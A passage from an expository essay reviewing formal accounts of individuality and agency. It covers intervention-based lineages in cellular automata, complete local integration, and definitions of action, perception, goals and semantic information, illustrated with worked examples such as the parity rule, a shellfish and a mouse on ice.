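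- A window transmits to a later one if it meets two conditions. A program of at most k bits can locate the later window, given the rule and the state of everything outside the first window. And for at least three quarters of all possible replacement contents, a program of at most k bits can work out the replacement from what then appears in the later window.
- A window is separated from a later one if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the later window contains at most k bits of information about the replacement.
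- A lineage is a series of windows, one for each time step, that meets two conditions. Neighbouring windows determine each other's contents to within k bits, and each window transmits to all the later ones.

The threshold k sets how much information may be missing. If k is too small, nothing qualifies, because even the simplest program has some length. If k is larger than the number of bits in the window, recovering a replacement is trivial, because the program can contain it. Doubrovinski therefore looks for results that hold over a wide range of k and treats the width of that range as a degree of individuality.

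The first condition on lineages is far too weak by itself. If the starting pattern is simple, a short program can reproduce the whole run, so even a window drifting through empty space meets the condition. That window fails the second condition because changes to the pattern do not affect it.

Exact copies show why the account needs interventions. Each copy determines the other to within a few bits, so comparing their contents cannot reveal whether there are two things or one. But changing one copy alters that copy's future and may never affect the other. Doubrovinski defines an individual at a given time as a group of lineages between which changes can pass, either directly or through other lineages in the group. An individual divides when its group later becomes two, and individuals fuse when their groups become one. Lineages that separate and later exchange information form a loop in the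 genealogy, as when bacteria pass genes to one another.

This gives a good answer for the hidden coin, at least if a long random string replaces the single bit. Changing the original string affects both copies, but changing one copy does not affect the other, so one individual has divided into two. The copies share an origin in the genealogy but still count as separate individuals.

### Identical runs, different individuals

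Doubrovinski proves that the run alone does not determine the individuals. The proof compares two automata, each a row of cells that hold two bits apiece. In the first automaton, nothing changes. In the second, the first bit of every cell stays in place and the second bit moves one cell to the right at each step. Both start with two copies of a string of q bits, stored some distance apart in the first bits, and with all the second bits set to 0. Moving a row of 0s changes nothing, so the two runs are identical.

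In the first automaton, replacing the contents of the left copy never affects the right copy. In the second, the replacement usually sets some of the second bits to 1, and these 1s travel to the right copy, carrying about q bits of information. For thresholds up to almost q, the copies are therefore separated in the first automaton but not in the second.

The copies in the second automaton are not one individual either. The copy on the right receives only the moving half of the replacement, which is too little for transmission at those thresholds. Because that half moves away, the copy on the left loses half of any change made to it, so after q steps it no longer qualifies as a lineage. The first automaton therefore has two individuals at these two places, and the second has none.

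A second proof shows that knowing the run and which changes affect which windows still isn't enough to identify lineages. Each cell holds several bits, say eight. One automaton moves the contents of every cell to the right unchanged. The other also moves them to the right, but replaces them with a 1 in the first position if the cell had an odd number of 1s, or a 0 if it had an even number, and 0s in the rest. If every cell already has that form at the start, the two runs are the same. Changes also affect the same windows in both, but a moving pattern of 100 cells passes on 800 bits about a change in the first automaton and 100 in the second. For thresholds up to almost 700 bits, only the pattern in the first automaton is a lineage.

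These results rule out any test that uses a single run without interventions. They don't rule out CLI, which uses the probabilities of many runs. If all starting states are equally likely, a cell and its successor have a CLI of 8 bits in the automaton that keeps everything and 1 bit in the other. The different scores distinguish the two automata, but both patterns are ι-entities because both scores are positive.

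### One square becomes four

The main worked example is the parity rule, under which a cell on a square grid becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1. A single 1 on an empty board becomes four 1s around an empty centre. After two steps there are four 1s at distance two from the centre, after three steps there are sixteen, and after four steps there are four again, at distance four. Likewise, if a larger pattern fits into a square of side q, the board contains four exact copies of it after any number of steps that is a power of two and at least q.

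Doubrovinski follows four square windows of side q that start at the parent and move up, down, left and right by one cell per step. At every step, the contents of each window determine the parent exactly, even when they look nothing like it. From step q onwards, a change to one window never reaches the others, because changes spread by at most one cell per step and the other windows are already too far ahead for a change to catch up. The parent is therefore one individual at the start and four from step q at the latest.

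This result holds for every k from a constant c up to q² minus another constant, a range of about q², the number of bits in the parent's square. The paper gives no value for either constant. If c were 100 bits, for instance, the range would be empty for every square up to ten cells on a side. One can avoid this problem by counting how many replacements produce the same result in the later window. Doubrovinski shows that transmission depends only on this number, apart from constants and the bits needed to locate the window. Under the parity rule, different replacements always produce different results in each moving window, so small squares divide as clearly as large ones.

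The theorem counts individuals among four windows that Doubrovinski chose in advance. A second theorem removes most of this choice by covering every later window that transmission can reach, provided the window is connected and close to the smallest possible size. At large powers of two, each such window lies almost entirely within one of the four moving squares, and any lineage made of such windows keeps to the same direction.

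The window must be connected. Otherwise, the outer half of the left copy and the outer half of the right copy could together count as a single window. That window would be the size of the parent, a short program could locate it, and it would determine the parent exactly, even though its halves belong to two separated individuals.

The results for times between the powers of two rest partly on calculation and conjecture. For a parent of side 4, a computer search covered all 4 × 4 windows at twelve time steps up to step 32. Exactly four windows determined the parent at ten of those steps. At steps 12 and 20 there were sixteen, because the board then consists of four displaced copies of an earlier board, each with four such windows. For parents of sides 2 and 3, searches for connected windows of any shape found only the four squares at the powers of two tested, but found additional windows at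 other times. Doubrovinski conjectures that the pattern for square windows holds for all sizes and times, and that the number of individuals remains four when all the lineages the method finds are counted.

The first theorem holds for every possible parent, including an empty square. Replacing the contents of an empty square sends information in the same four directions, so by these definitions a patch of empty space also divides into four individuals. The theorem identifies where the rule carries information, but it gives no reason to treat a pattern as an entity and not the empty space beside it.

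The genealogy also does not show whether the parent made its copies. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) takes up this question. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine contains a description of itself, which it copies and uses to build a new machine. The offspring therefore inherit changes to the description but not changes to the rest of the machine. Under the parity rule, the automaton's law copies every pattern in the same way. The companion paper proves, in an abstract model, that no test based only on the observed run can determine whether a machine was built from its description or merely copied.

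### The ship of Theseus and things that heal

In one version of the ship of Theseus, the owners store the old planks and later build a second ship from them, and philosophers disagree about which ship is the original. Doubrovinski argues that the original ship has divided. Before the owners remove any planks, a change to the ship affects both later ships, one through the hull and the other through the planks. Afterwards, a change to the hull affects only the repaired ship, and a change to the stored planks affects only the reassembled one. For each threshold there is a definite time of division, and the question of which ship is the original has no further answer.

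This solution is appealing, but the repaired ship does not seem to meet the formal definition. A lineage has to preserve all but at most k bits of the detail that someone could have changed at the start. Suppose a sailor carves a name into an old plank. The name ends up on the reassembled ship, while the repaired ship gets a blank new plank. The reassembled ship is therefore the only descendant, unless the carpenters copy every mark onto the new planks or k is large enough to cover everything lost with the old wood.

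This difficulty is more serious for organisms, which persist largely by undoing changes. A healed cut leaves little or no trace in the later animal, so healing lowers transmission. The definition also covers every possible content of the window, almost all of which would replace the animal with a random arrangement of matter. Transmission therefore measures how well a region preserves arbitrary information, while an organism needs to preserve only a few of its features and correct the rest.

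Gliders may fail for a similar reason. In the Game of Life, a 3 × 3 square has 46 possible contents with at most two live cells. If there are no other live cells nearby, all 46 leave an empty board after one step, so no one can tell from a later window which of them was there. Doubrovinski does not provide the calculation needed to determine whether a glider qualifies as a lineage at a reasonable threshold.

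### Choices that remain

Doubrovinski uses a table to compare the account with four other approaches on seven conditions, such as distinguishing exact copies, allowing parts to change and representing division and fusion. The account meets all seven, some with qualifications. The measures of Krakauer and colleagues fail four, and integrated information theory fails two because it analyses a system at one time. Doubrovinski leaves four entries undecided for the approach based on organisational closure. Doubrovinski calls the judgements of the other approaches provisional and says the table is not a ranking. It could hardly serve as one, because Doubrovinski's definitions were designed to meet these seven conditions.

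CLI is not in the comparison. It allows an individual's parts to change, but it would fail the condition on copies, because of the hidden coin, and it would also fail the condition that a test apply to a single run. Doubrovinski's account needs no probabilities for different histories, but it still involves some weighting. It requires success for three quarters of all replacements, which gives each replacement the same weight, much as Biehl's uniform start gives each starting state the same weight.

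The account also assumes a division of the system into parts that can be changed independently, because interventions can show whether one part affects another only after someone has decided what the parts are. Renaming the cells makes no difference beyond small shifts in the threshold, but a description that mixes the contents of different cells can change the result. If every reversible way of encoding the whole board were allowed, a run would have no parts, and two copies would be indistinguishable from one.

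The definitions are also hard to apply, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Counting replacements avoids this problem for most of the definition of transmission, but the number of possible contents grows from 65,536 for a 4 × 4 window to about 10³⁰ for a 10 × 10 window. Algebra can replace the count for the parity rule because the effects of separate changes add together. Most automata, including the Game of Life, lack this property.

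The method can start from any window, so it produces a vast nested collection of candidates. To choose among them, Doubrovinski proposes a test of autonomy. A window is autonomous if changes inside it reach some later window in full, while changes in a surrounding strip of cells contribute at most k bits to that later window. This condition is an interventional counterpart of a Markov blanket. Under the parity rule, the test gives the same result for all windows of the same shape, regardless of position or contents, so it can't be used to choose among them.

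A rule that favoured some windows over others would need boundaries, and two simple ways of adding them fail. If a membrane consists of ordinary cell states, a random change to those cells breaks it. If the rule itself contains permanent walls, they already isolate the regions inside them, and measuring information adds nothing. Doubrovinski concludes that the membrane has to repair itself, but no one has yet constructed a rule in which the test provably selects what such membranes enclose. The membrane would have to erase changes to itself while the interior preserved almost any change, whereas a living cell repairs both.

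## Whether an integrated individual is an agent

Rocks and soap bubbles should both pass the test of complete local integration (CLI), although neither does anything that most people would call acting. Biehl uses CLI only to find entities, and counts as agents only those that also act, perceive and pursue goals. His thesis defines action and perception but not goals.

If physical laws determine everything that happens, with or without some randomness, it is unclear what is left for an agent to do. Biehl points out that regions of space containing humans still differ from regions without them, and are usually far more dangerous, although the same laws hold in both. He looks for this kind of difference in very simple universes, such as cellular automata, to ensure that his account of agents is compatible with uniform laws.

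### Rewards without a border

In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols, and some of the environment's symbols are rewards. The paper defines an agent's intelligence as its expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Because rewards pass from the environment to the agent, the definition requires a boundary between them. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that this boundary is a strong assumption, since real agents do not start out fully formed.

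In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the border between agent and environment in two steps. They first moved the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can overwrite both. At each time step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. Even after the first step, no agent does at least as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every time step to that agent's program and 1 to every other.

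In the second step, the environment also carries out the agent's computations. Separate actions and observations then drop out of the formula, which leaves only a sequence of states:

V(history) = Σ p(next state | history) × [ weight × u(extended history) + V(extended history) ]

The sum runs over possible next states, u is a utility function that the analyst chooses, and the weight sets how much each step counts. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

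After the first step, no term in this formula has to refer to an agent. Orseau and Ring describe the "state" as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function uses. The window might follow a "heart" pattern that drifts away from its original cells. It might also cover the entire board, with a utility that counts all live cells, in which case the formula scores a whole universe. This raises questions that they list but do not answer, including where an agent's boundary is and what it means for an agent to live or die. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no method for estimating the environment's probabilities, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes.

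A test for individuals could supply the missing window by identifying which variables, at each step, belong to the thing whose reward counts. CLI would need a further rule to do this, because the same cells usually belong to many overlapping ι-entities, each with a different window.

### What an entity does

People do not call a sunrise an action, because they understand the mechanism and can predict it. Biehl and Polani observe that the events people do call actions tend to have causes hidden inside a body or too complicated to follow. Their definition turns this into a strict form of unpredictability. An entity x acts between steps t and t + 1 if some other possible history contains an entity y such that:

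- x and y occupy the same variables at step t.
- Everything outside them has the same values at step t in both histories.
- x and y differ at step t + 1.

The two histories can differ in the values of the variables or in which variables the entity occupies, as when a glider could have gone one way or another. Any observer outside the entity is part of its surroundings, so it is in the same state in both histories and cannot predict which continuation will follow. The definition therefore does not have to specify what an observer is.

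An invented shellfish shows how this works. Its shell is either open or closed, and its next state depends on its present state and on the light:

| Shell now | Dark | Dim | Bright | Glaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Opens | Opens | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| Open | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open | Closes |

If every possible history of the shell counts as an entity, the shell acts only in bright light. There it stays as it was, open or closed, and either outcome is an action. In the other three conditions, the light alone determines the next state, so the shell does not act.

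Biehl and Polani prove a general version of this for any system already divided into an agent process and an environment process. Actions are possible at a step exactly when the conditional entropy H(S′|E) is greater than zero, a condition called non-heteronomy. If the four light levels are equally likely at every step, the shell is open two thirds of the time in the long run, and H(S′|E) is ¼ × 0.918, or about 0.23 bits, all of which comes from bright light.

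The definition is so broad that even something that never changes can count as acting. In the system of two constant bits, a row of 0s acts at every step, because a row of 1s could have occupied the same variables beside the same neighbour. The definition doesn't require x and y to have been alike at step t, so "could have continued differently" may only mean "could have been different all along".

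It can also be too strict. Suppose a gauge beside the shellfish always shows whether the shell is open. An open and a closed shell then never have identical surroundings, so the shell no longer counts as acting, whatever the light, although nothing about the animal has changed. Biehl and Polani can reply that some events are actions for certain observers and predictable for others, so the shell would still act for anyone who could not see the gauge. This reply is reasonable, but it makes action depend on the observer, which their stricter definition was meant to avoid.

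### What an entity perceives

Biehl and Polani count every effect of the environment on an entity as perception. A pattern already contains the results of those effects, so they compare all entities that share the same past up to step t and still exist at step t + 1. They group these entities into branches according to what they are like at t + 1, then calculate the probability of each branch for each possible environment at step t. Two environments that give all the branches the same probabilities count as the same perception.

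A closed shellfish has two perceptions. Dark and dim are one, because both make it open, and bright and glaring are the other. An open shellfish also has two, but it groups dark, dim and bright together and separates only glaring. So what the shellfish can distinguish depends on its state. When the entities are the histories of an agent process, this definition of perception gives the same perceptions as the standard one.

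The probabilities of the branches are meaningful only if two entities with the same past never occur together in one history and differ later. Biehl and Polani call this condition non-interpenetration, and the ι-entities do not meet it. In the constant bits, for example, the first two cells of a row and the whole row begin identically, always occur together and differ at the third step. One can still define perceptions by choosing a subset of entities that exclude one another, but the choice is arbitrary and affects the result. The entities that CLI finds therefore have no unique perceptions, even though CLI and the definition of perception come from the same research programme.

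### Random events and missing goals

No observer can predict an event that is independent of everything else, so such an event would count as an action. Biehl and Polani admit that this conflicts with intuition. They leave such events to be excluded by the choice of entities or by a later definition of goals.

CLI excludes the extreme case of a coin tossed afresh at every step. The coin's values are independent, so no ι-entity contains only that coin at two successive steps, and an action requires an entity that exists at both. But very little dependence is enough for an almost random variable to count as acting. If a fair bit keeps its value 51 per cent of the time, two 0s in a row have probability 0.255, instead of the 0.25 that independence would give. Their CLI is about 0.03 bits, so they form an ι-entity, and it acts because two 1s could have occurred instead.

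The rest therefore depends on goals, which Biehl and Polani do not formally define. They suggest that independent events are of little use for reaching a goal, but note that random number generators may be a counterexample. In rock, paper, scissors, for instance, a player who chooses at random gives an opponent no pattern to exploit. A definition of goals that excluded all random events would exclude this strategy.

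### Whether an open choice weakens integration

If an agent's past leaves its next move open, one might expect the past and the move to be less integrated than in a thing that has no alternatives. The following calculation is original and comes from none of the published work. Treat the past as one block and the continuation as another. Their specific local integration (SLI) is

log₂ [ p(continuation | past) / p(continuation) ]

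Let the past have probability 0.1:

| How often this past continues this way | Overall probability of the continuation | SLI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 (it arises nowhere else) | 3.32 |
| Half the time | 0.05 (it arises nowhere else) | 3.32 |
| Always | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| Half the time | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| One time in ten | 0.4 | −2.00 |

An open choice does not lower the value when only this past leads to the continuation. The choice halves both the continuation's probability given the past and its overall probability, so the ratio between them stays the same. When many other pasts lead to the same continuation, the choice lowers the value by 1 bit, from 1.32 to 0.32.

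The last row is more troubling for a theory of agents. The past makes the continuation less likely than it is in general, so the two do not form an ι-entity. Taken literally, this means that an individual that acted out of character would stop existing when it did so. This is probably not a problem for animals, because the exact arrangement of a particular animal after an unusual leap almost never arises without that animal before it. It matters a great deal in small systems, and is why no ι-entity in the system of two noisy bits includes a flip.

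### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve could, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

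The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but it slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. These probabilities swap if an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that has learned about the change then chooses left.

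Experiments of this kind can also show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that intervenes on variables and on the rules connecting them. It labels some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions. The most restrictive is that decisions and goals connected to one another all belong to a single agent.

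This approach supplies the goals missing from the work of Biehl and Polani, and it depends on what a system would do, not on whether its parts tend to occur together. It can also identify something other than the individual as the agent. A thermostat does not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains a machine-learning program as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

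Someone has to choose the variables before applying the method, so part of an agent's border is assumed from the start. The choice affects which variables come out as decisions or goals, and perhaps whether any agent appears at all. Given the variables, the algorithm works out which decisions belong to the same agent by checking whether they serve connected goals. But it doesn't identify the matter that makes those decisions. In a cellular automaton, where the variables are cells, it offers no way to discover that a moving group of cells is a mouse.

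### Information that keeps a system in existence

A system usually shares some information with its environment, but only part of it is causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) call this part semantic information.

One can measure the value of a system's information about its environment by scrambling the connection between the two and comparing how well the system survives with and without the scrambling. Rocks moved to different fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean would be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where will often starve if someone moves it to another forest. The information in the bird's memory therefore has a high value,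 while the rock's and the hurricane's have almost none. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

The amount of semantic information is the least information about its environment that a system can keep without reducing its chances of survival. For example, if a bird carries 2 bits about which of four trees hides its food and 1 bit about something irrelevant, its semantic information is 2 bits and its semantic efficiency is two thirds, because 2 of its 3 bits matter to its survival.

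This gives a principled reason to separate birds from rocks, which CLI does not. It also takes continued existence as the standard, so the bird needs no goal assigned from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure existence by how low the entropy of the system's states remains, and they accept that other measures are possible. The standard of continued existence fits organisms well, but it does not count information that an agent uses to its own detriment, as a bee does when it dies stinging an intruder.

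The measures require the analyst to first divide the world into system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose removing this choice by searching for the division, timescale and starting probabilities that maximise semantic information, which might locate agents automatically. But two unrelated birds in separate forests generally have twice as much semantic information together as one bird alone, so maximising the amount alone would select the pair over either bird. Maximising efficiency would not favour the pair, but if both birds are equally efficient, it would not favour a single bird either.

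### Beliefs that an observer can assign

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Nathaniel Virgo, Biehl and Simon McGregor instead ask when an observer may consistently treat a machine's states as beliefs. An interpretation map assigns each state a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The map is consistent if, whenever the machine receives new data, its next state corresponds to the beliefs a reasoner should hold after seeing those data.

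Suppose a coin lands on one side two times in three, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. A counter starts at zero, goes up by one for each head and goes down by one for each tail. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If a count of n is interpreted as a belief that those odds are 2ⁿ to 1, the counter updates that belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

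The same counter supports other interpretations. If the coin lands on its favoured side three times in four, a count of n can stand for odds of 3ⁿ to 1, and every update is again correct. Virgo and colleagues accept that interpretation involves some choice. An observer can consistently interpret even a rock as a reasoner that is certain of something and therefore never changes its mind. To assign goals as well, the observer would have to add rewards and require the machine's outputs to be good choices given its beliefs.

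This makes the approach better at ruling out claims than at finding agents. It can show that a proposed account of what a system believes contradicts how the system changes, but the existence of a consistent account is only weak evidence that the system is an agent. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) uses the same maps to connect beliefs with the internal models that control theory attributes to successful controllers. Both approaches take the machine and its inputs as given, so they assume the boundary between the system and its environment.

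### Conditions proposed in 2025 and 2026

Several newer proposals set conditions that any agent must meet. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system turns inputs into outputs. Some systems react without memory, like a simple thermostat. Others have memory but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. In a third class, the system's own activity changes the rule:

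T(next) = G(T, output)

where T is the present transformation and G determines how it changes. Kagan and colleagues consider membership of this class necessary for agency but not sufficient.

They simulated one device of each kind. The second was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past input. Under a regular input, the plot of its output against its input traced the same loop repeatedly. When they added a slow mechanism that adjusted the device's sensitivity to its own recent activity, the loop drifted.

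The difference is visible, but it depends on how one describes the device. The adjustable sensitivity itself changes by a fixed rule, G, so if one counts it as part of the device's memory, the third device becomes a more complicated member of the second class. In a cellular automaton the underlying rule never changes, so a pattern can belong to the third class only under a larger-scale description. Kagan and colleagues take the system and its inputs as given, although they mention that borders are fuzzy when one system operates inside another.

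Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, propose that a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must compress its many small-scale states into a few large-scale variables that constrain what the small parts do, and it must generate this organisation itself. On their account, a steam-engine governor fails the first condition because its arms control the valve directly, without compressing any information. Large language models meet the first but fail the second because designers set the training objective. A bacterium meets both. *Escherichia coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen, and populations can evolve to lose this response if the two changes no longer occur together.

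Evolution shaped that bacterium much as training shapes a program, and no individual bacterium chose the link between warmth and oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki's distinction therefore depends on what the organisation is for, since a bacterium's regulation keeps it alive. This is close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard, and measuring survival would be easier than judging what generated the organisation. Horibe and Suzuki apply their conditions to systems they have already picked out and provide no method for finding a system's border.

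LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, proved a narrower result. A system faces an unpredictable challenge with two equally likely forms, and each form needs a different response. The only route from challenge to response runs through a sensor, an internal channel and an action. If the system responds wrongly with probability ε, where ε is below ½, each link in this chain must carry at least

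1 − h(ε) bits

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. In their test case the sensor, the internal channel and the action fail with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10. The system responds correctly 78.8 per cent of the time, so each link must carry at least 0.25 bits. The actual amounts are 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53.

Reversing the system's policy so that it gave the opposite response lowered the success rate to 21.2 per cent, although every link carried exactly as much information as before. A measure based only on how much information the links carry therefore cannot distinguish a system that helps itself from one that harms itself.

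The same argument applies to CLI. Reversing an output only swaps the names of its two values, so each pattern in one system corresponds to a pattern with the same probability in the other. The two systems therefore have the same number of ι-entities, with the same scores. This means that even high integration cannot substitute for a goal.

LuValle and colleagues acknowledge that the observer imposes the border. In their experiments with cellular automata, widening the central region from six cells to twenty reversed which side influenced the other more, but it also changed which cells followed which rule. They suggest testing whether results hold across many plausible borders of one fixed system, but have not yet done so. They also warn that consistent results would not be enough, because an inert object might be equally unresponsive wherever one drew the border.

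### A team with one goal

These proposals all concern what else an integrated individual needs to be an agent, but an agent might not need to be integrated. For example, two guards might each look after one door of a building, and both want the building secure, which requires both doors to be shut. Each succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the other. Both doors are then shut with probability 0.81, the product of the two individual probabilities, so the pattern has an SLI of zero and the guards do not form an ι-entity. They are also separate under integrated information theory, because cutting the connections between them loses nothing.

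The two guards look much more like one agent by the standard of adaptation. If someone removes the second door and tells the first guard, shutting the first door no longer makes the building secure, and the guard has no reason to continue. The first guard's behaviour depends on what shutting the second door would achieve, even though the two guards' successes are independent on an ordinary day. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent. In their example of a robot helping a human, it merges the two, which they regard as a mistake. For a team, merging may be what we want.

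A defender of CLI could extend the pattern to include something that connects the guards, such as a lamp that lights only when both doors are shut. The two shut doors and the lit lamp would then have a CLI of log₂(1 / 0.9), or about 0.15 bits, so they would form an ι-entity. But the lamp would do the same for two strangers in different cities. The defender could instead extend the pattern back to the meeting where the guards received their instructions. That connects the guards through a common origin, but two copies of a newspaper are connected in the same way.

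It seems better to accept that a loosely connected system like the team can be an agent with respect to a particular goal than to say that there are only two agents who cooperate. The two-agent view fits Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent be an individual, but it makes that requirement true by definition. It is also hard to reconcile with the evolved networks that controlled an artificial animal perfectly with no integrated information. Each guard may still need to be an integrated individual, because someone has to remember the goal from one day to the next and notice when a door is open.
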